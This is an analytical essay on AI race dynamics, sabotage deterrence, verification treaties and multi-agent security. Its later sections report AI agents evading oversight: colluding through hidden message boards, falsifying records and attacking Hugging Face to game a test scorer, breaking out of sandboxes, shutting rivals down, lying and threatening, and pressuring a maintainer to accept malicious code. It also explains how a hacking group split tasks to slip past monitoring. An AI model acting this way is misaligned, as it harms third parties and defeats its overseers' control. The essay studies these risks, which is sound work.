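| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

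The rival is always four months behind, but the gap in capability grows tenfold by month four, then stops growing because both developers are moving at the faster pace. If AI reached a ceiling after 50 months' worth of progress, the leader would get there in month five and the rival in month nine, and the gap would close. The leader would have only a few months with AI that nobody else could match, and any weapons it designed would still take time to build.

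### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on leads comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest are Chinese, so they also give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

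Epoch AI averaged the lag between open and closed models over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Its test was lenient, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raises the lag to six months. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points at 14 a year.

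Open models lag further behind on tests that their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months.

It isn't clear whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. But the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

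The gap in capability can grow even as the lag in time shrinks. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* put that model, an earlier Moonshot release, at least four months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Four months of progress is about 5 ECI points at a pace of 14 points a year, and nearly 10 at Anthropic's recent pace of 29.

All these comparisons use public models, so they miss any that the leading developers haven't released. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months in 2026, as long as the lag that Epoch AI measured.

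### How followers catch up

Followers learn from published research and hire people who know how the leaders work. They can also imitate a stronger model by training their own on its answers to large numbers of questions, a method called distillation. Zvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this explains only part of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 performs. Much of the rest came from making the model very large, with 2.8 trillion weights.

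Distillation works only if the follower can use the stronger model. During an intelligence explosion, a lab might keep its best models for its own research, which would leave rivals unable to distill them just when its lead was growing fastest. Hiring the lab's staff might also help less if AI had done most of the research and the staff didn't fully understand it.

A rival could still get a leading lab's model immediately by stealing its weights. For comparison, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would fit on a portable drive.

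A thief would also need chips. One recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more, and automating research would take far more. Suppose the thief has a fifth of the leader's chips and can run a fifth as many AI researchers. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.7, the thief's software would improve about a third as fast as the leader's. The thief would match the leader on the day of the theft, then fall behind again unless it could keep stealing.

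### How well labs protect their weights

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a lab's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
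| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections with Claude Opus 4 that were roughly at level 3. The company designed them to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted it. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most labs "remarkably lax" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Security was one reason Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, so the company evidently still saw weaknesses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring labs to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection.

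*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They think it is implausible that AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Closing every route for spying, they say, could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They would aim to stop terrorists and rogue insiders instead.

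If they are right, the case for racing is weaker than it looks. When a country races ahead without being able to protect its model weights, a rival can steal them and skip much of the work of developing its own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't steal or match a superintelligence might try to stop anyone from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already deters states, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument goes like this:

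1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
4. They are able to, because AI projects are easy to spy on and easy to damage.
5. A state that expects sabotage won't make the attempt.

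Sabotage could escalate gradually. A state might begin by spying on a lab's messages, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research. They also want states to agree on which acts would bring which response, to build data centres far from cities and to avoid fortifying them.

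### Whether rivals would notice in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals would notice a breakthrough, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Detection is hardest for an intelligence explosion driven by software, which needs no new chips.

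A state could therefore miss a rival's real acceleration, or attack a rival because of an imaginary one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that spies would detect this 90% of the time if it were true, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. An alarm would then be right only about a third of the time, and leaders would have to decide on that basis whether to attack.

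METR's experience at Anthropic suggests how hard it would be for a rival to judge a lab's speed-up. Even with inside access, METR's team thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A spy agency might see documents that Anthropic kept from METR, but nobody at the company would help it interpret them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. The United States hasn't said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

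That comparison is loose, because everyone would notice a blackout, while labs are automating research gradually and in private. People already disagree about what a figure like Anthropic's 26% means.

### Whether sabotage would work against software

Destroying a data centre would mainly cause delay, because the ideas behind the AI would remain and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. If a country's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, losing half of it would set the country back about seven months. Hendrycks and Khoja think the damage could last longer, because the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

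An attack that delayed the leading country by seven months would erase a four-month lead and put the attacker ahead. The country it had attacked would then have a strong reason to do the same.

Covert sabotage is less provocative. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a lab might mistake an attack for a bug. But a lab that blames a bug will try again, so covert sabotage can delay a project without deterring the next one.

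Defence is difficult too. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. But Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

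### Whether the threat is stable

Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, pointed out that a state which gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It might as well try. Let *P* be the value of succeeding, *c* any extra cost of being sabotaged, beyond the loss of the project, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. The threat deters a state only if:

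s > P ÷ (P + c)

If *P* is 10, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time when *c* is 1, but just over half the time when *c* is 10. Deterrence is much easier if the attacker also threatens something besides the AI project, but that makes a wider war more likely. Fear of losing control would also make deterrence easier, because it lowers *P*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They don't think a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response.

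The threat of attack may also encourage states to strike first. Arnold describes how a state might reason that its rivals will attack if they think it is close to superintelligence, so it should attack them first. Nuclear powers can wait because each knows it could still retaliate after being hit, but a state that loses its AI project may have no comparable way to retaliate. *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium.

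Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. I think they are right about the cause of the dangers, but this doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage would reduce them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

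### Agreements that rivals can check

States could instead agree not to make the attempt. The AI Futures Project describes such an agreement in detail in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that the group recommends but doesn't predict. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. The two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions and check that the ban holds. Life in the scenario still changes very quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

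The plan also gets rid of the lead. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the plan makes AI research transparent and lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. Nobody has much reason to strike first when no rival is about to win. But the United States would have to give up an advantage it now protects with export controls, and it would need to be very sure that its rivals weren't cheating.

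A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the compute used in training and track chips to enforce the limit. It admits that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. A fixed limit would weaken over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a permitted training run would achieve what takes 81 times as much compute today. An agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms.

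Chips are easier to check than algorithms because they are physical objects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several methods. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from how long signals take to reach it. It can be set to connect only to chips on an approved list, and tamper-evident cameras can show that it hasn't left the building. An AI inspector might one day examine a lab's code and report only whether the lab was complying.

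Some of these checks separate training from inference, but automated researchers do much of their work through inference. A data centre full of them could look much like one that serves customers, so inspectors would need to know what the AIs were working on.

Agreements and threats may also depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium without inspections would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to make states accept inspections. But a state could punish cheating in ways that carry less risk of war, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

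### What a slow takeoff would change

If inspectors take two months to discover a secret project running at ten times today's pace, the project gains 20 months' worth of today's progress. At twice today's pace, it gains only four months' worth. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a gain of a few months would probably not be decisive. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce in a slow takeoff. Rivals would also be less tempted to act on a false alarm, because they would lose less by waiting another month for better evidence.

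Followers would also have more time to copy ideas and imitate models before the gap became large. Chan and colleagues note that such diffusion could help preserve checks on power. But it would bring more countries close to the frontier, so any agreement would need more of them to sign and let inspectors in.

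## Security when many AI agents interact

Threats and treaties can work on a government because it acts more or less as one party, but an automated AI lab would be more like a crowd, perhaps of millions of AI researchers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that any AI that transforms society will involve many agents, because AI is so easy to copy.

According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a team of more than 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 spent eight days building a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. The model had also improved, so the comparison can't show how much the size of the team mattered.

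### Safe alone, unsafe together

In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. The case, which Hammond and colleagues mention as a harmless curiosity, shows how sensible rules can combine badly. Suppose one bot always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 25% more because its seller has better reviews. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Testing either bot against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

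This is a cascading failure, in which each agent's response sets off the next. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They want a separate field, multi-agent security, to protect these systems against harms that do not appear in any agent on its own. Monitoring what agents write to each other may not be enough, because agents can hide messages in innocent-looking text.

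People can also misuse agents by splitting a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that used Claude this way for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split up the campaign, then gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. No agent had a reason to refuse its task, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the harm because it was spread across all the agents.

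### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only two.

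Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In one test, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Each agent gained by taking a little more, and others often responded by taking more too.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Their profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Without needing to be told to collude, the algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other.

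The language models in these experiments are old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

Anderson gives newer examples. Anthropic put Claude agents in a shared codebase and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to malware that copied itself. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced the behaviour partly to training that was supposed to make Claude harder for other agents to exploit. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out, so developers can fix such problems once they find them, but they still need agents that can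 protect themselves from cheating without cheating others.

### How bad instructions spread

Agents constantly read text that other agents have written. If a message persuades an agent to break its rules and pass the message on, it can spread like an infection. Whether it dies out depends on a reproduction number like the *k* of Fermi's reactor:

R = agents contacted × chance that each one accepts the message

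Imagine a very large population in which each infected agent contacts 20 others once and then stops. The table starts with 100 infected agents.

| Chance of accepting | R | New infections in round 10 | New infections in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 619 | 3,834 |

The threshold is 5%, or one in 20. At 4%, the infection reaches about 500 agents in total, including the first 100, and then dies out. At 6%, it keeps growing until the population runs short of uninfected agents.

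A filter can stop the spread if it blocks more than 1 − 1/R of the messages. When R is 1.2, it has to block only 17%. But copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so a message that works on one may work on nearly all of them. If 90% accept it, R is 18 and the filter has to block more than 94%.

The threshold also depends on the size of the group. If every post on a shared message board reaches 500 agents, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A team's defences could therefore become inadequate as it grows, even if no individual agent becomes easier to fool.

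Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is currently easy to prevent misaligned ideas from spreading between agents. This is reassuring, but ideas that researchers plant in an experiment may spread less easily than those that arise on their own. Agents can also go wrong together without influencing each other. If thousands of them work in the same codebase, something in it could mislead them all at once, even if ideas rarely spread between them.

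### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

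Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They thought an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about how to fool it.

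The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The group developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky plans. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them to volunteer.

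The group also had trouble with false identities, because anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody intended. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, which prove that messages come from the same sender. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Anderson, writing on the day the investigation came out, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop it.

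That 90% probably overstates how readily a typical agent would join. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI had launched, and most had found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had switched off that model's usual safeguards against hacking for the test. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring.

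Training may have made the agents more obedient to each other. Developers train models to work as subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes this training played an important role. If so, the ability to take orders from other agents, which makes large teams useful, also made this team dangerous.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even with much more time. By contrast, Anderson reports an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents using the same amount of computation. Both could be right, because separate agents can easily divide up a search for flaws, while an attack on a company may require agents to combine their discoveries.

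The investigation had serious limits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

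Luck may have helped end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. It had cleared an earlier board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

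Anderson describes similar coordination among copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which worked together through public code repositories in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model also pressured a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable.

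Anderson also suspects that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent that wants something difficult has more reason to recruit help. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this. The agents looked for help when they got stuck, but even as an organised group they never seem to have wanted much more than to pass the test.

### Why testing one agent isn't enough

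Individual models have become much better at staying within the limits set for them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around a model's test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could not be solved any other way, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

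Even a low breakout rate can make a breakout likely in a large team. If 100 agents each faced one of these scenarios and behaved independently, the chance that at least one would break out would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or 96%. To keep that chance below 1% for a team of 1,000, each agent would have to break out in fewer than about one in 100,000 scenarios. An agent that breaks out can also tell the others how to do it.

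Copies of a model don't behave independently, though. If all 100 always made the same choice, the chance of a breakout would be only 3.1%, but then all 100 would break out together. The average number of breakouts is the same in both cases, so a developer that looks only at the average can't tell whether to expect frequent small incidents or rare large ones.

Tests of whole teams could show which is more likely, but Anderson found few in the safety reports that developers had published by August. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier Claude models did that it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

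### An AI and its successor

An AI that builds a better AI faces the same problem as its human developers, because the successor may not do what its builder wants. Gans (2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a superintelligence might therefore refrain from building a better AI.

Gans starts from a familiar thought experiment in which an AI that only wants to make paperclips takes over the world to get the materials. In his model, the AI can't gain that much power alone and has to build another AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger, with its own goal, and would want all the resources it could get, so it would take the paperclip maker's too. The paperclip maker foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never builds the stronger AI.

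Gans's conclusion depends on the paperclip maker being sure to lose by building a successor. Suppose it can make one tonne of paperclips alone, 100 tonnes with an obedient successor, and none if the successor disobeys. On average, it gains by building the successor if the chance of obedience is above 1%. Human developers are already taking this kind of gamble.

Gans raises two objections to his own argument. An AI might be better than people at giving its successor the right goal, though he doubts this would remove the conflict. Or an AI might improve itself without creating a separate AI, in which case the danger returns. He leaves open whether an AI could change itself that much and keep its original goal.

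Even if Gans is right, his argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. His paperclip maker still builds AIs that specialise in research, because he assumes those AIs can't seize anything. The Hugging Face attack makes that assumption look weak, since agents that were only supposed to complete a test took control of other people's computers.

An AI might also try to pass on its own goals. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In that case, the AI would have less reason to hold back.

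Goals could also drift by accident. If each AI had a 98% chance of passing the intended goals intact to its successor, the goals would survive ten generations 82% of the time and fifty generations only 36% of the time. That chance could rise over time, because more capable AIs may also be better at aligning their successors. Many safety researchers hope to use AI this way.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people could hand over alignment research completely. If AI does all later alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right without knowing what its successors will be like. People could keep approving each step, but they might end up approving arguments they can't follow.

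In October, Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people couldn't understand at all.

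He also shows that a developer's choice to start a self-improving AI depends on whether two would be more dangerous than one. Suppose starting an AI is worth 1 to its developer but causes expected damage of 1.5 to each of two developers. If a second AI would add another 1.5 of damage, neither developer should start, whatever the other does. But if one flaw would make both AIs fail in the same way, the second adds no damage. A developer whose rival has already started then loses only 0.5 by starting its own AI, compared with 1.5 by staying out. Developers can therefore talk themselves into starting more easily if they think their AIs share the same flaws.

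### Intelligence as a society

Large groups of agents can also be seen in a more hopeful way. Describing a research system made up of several Claude agents, Anthropic compares such groups to human societies, whose abilities have grown far more than those of individual people. On this view, a rise to superintelligence might resemble the growth of a civilisation more than the arrival of a single genius.

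According to Hammond and colleagues, having many agents could spread the gains from AI more widely, help people cooperate, and keep a system working when one part fails. The agents could also check each other's work, provided they don't collude.

The comparison with human societies is a good one, but not entirely comforting. Societies use rules and ways of proving identity to make large groups work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face invented rough versions of both within five days and used them to cheat. Coordination makes a group more effective at whatever it is trying to do, so a safe society of agents would also need people who can see what the agents are doing and stop them.

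### What a fast takeoff would change

None of the incidents so far needed a fast takeoff. Pricing algorithms seem to have colluded years before modern chatbots existed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. But a fast takeoff could make it harder to catch goals drifting from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation takes months, people have time to study an AI before it builds its successor. In a fast takeoff, several generations could pass before anyone noticed that the goals had changed.

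Faster AI progress would also make investigations less useful. Wijk and colleagues published their report about six weeks after the attack. At ten times today's pace, a lab would make more than a year's progress in that time, and the findings would describe models it had already replaced.

Chan and colleagues note that attacks and defences in computer security might both move at the speed of AI, so neither side would necessarily fall behind. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.
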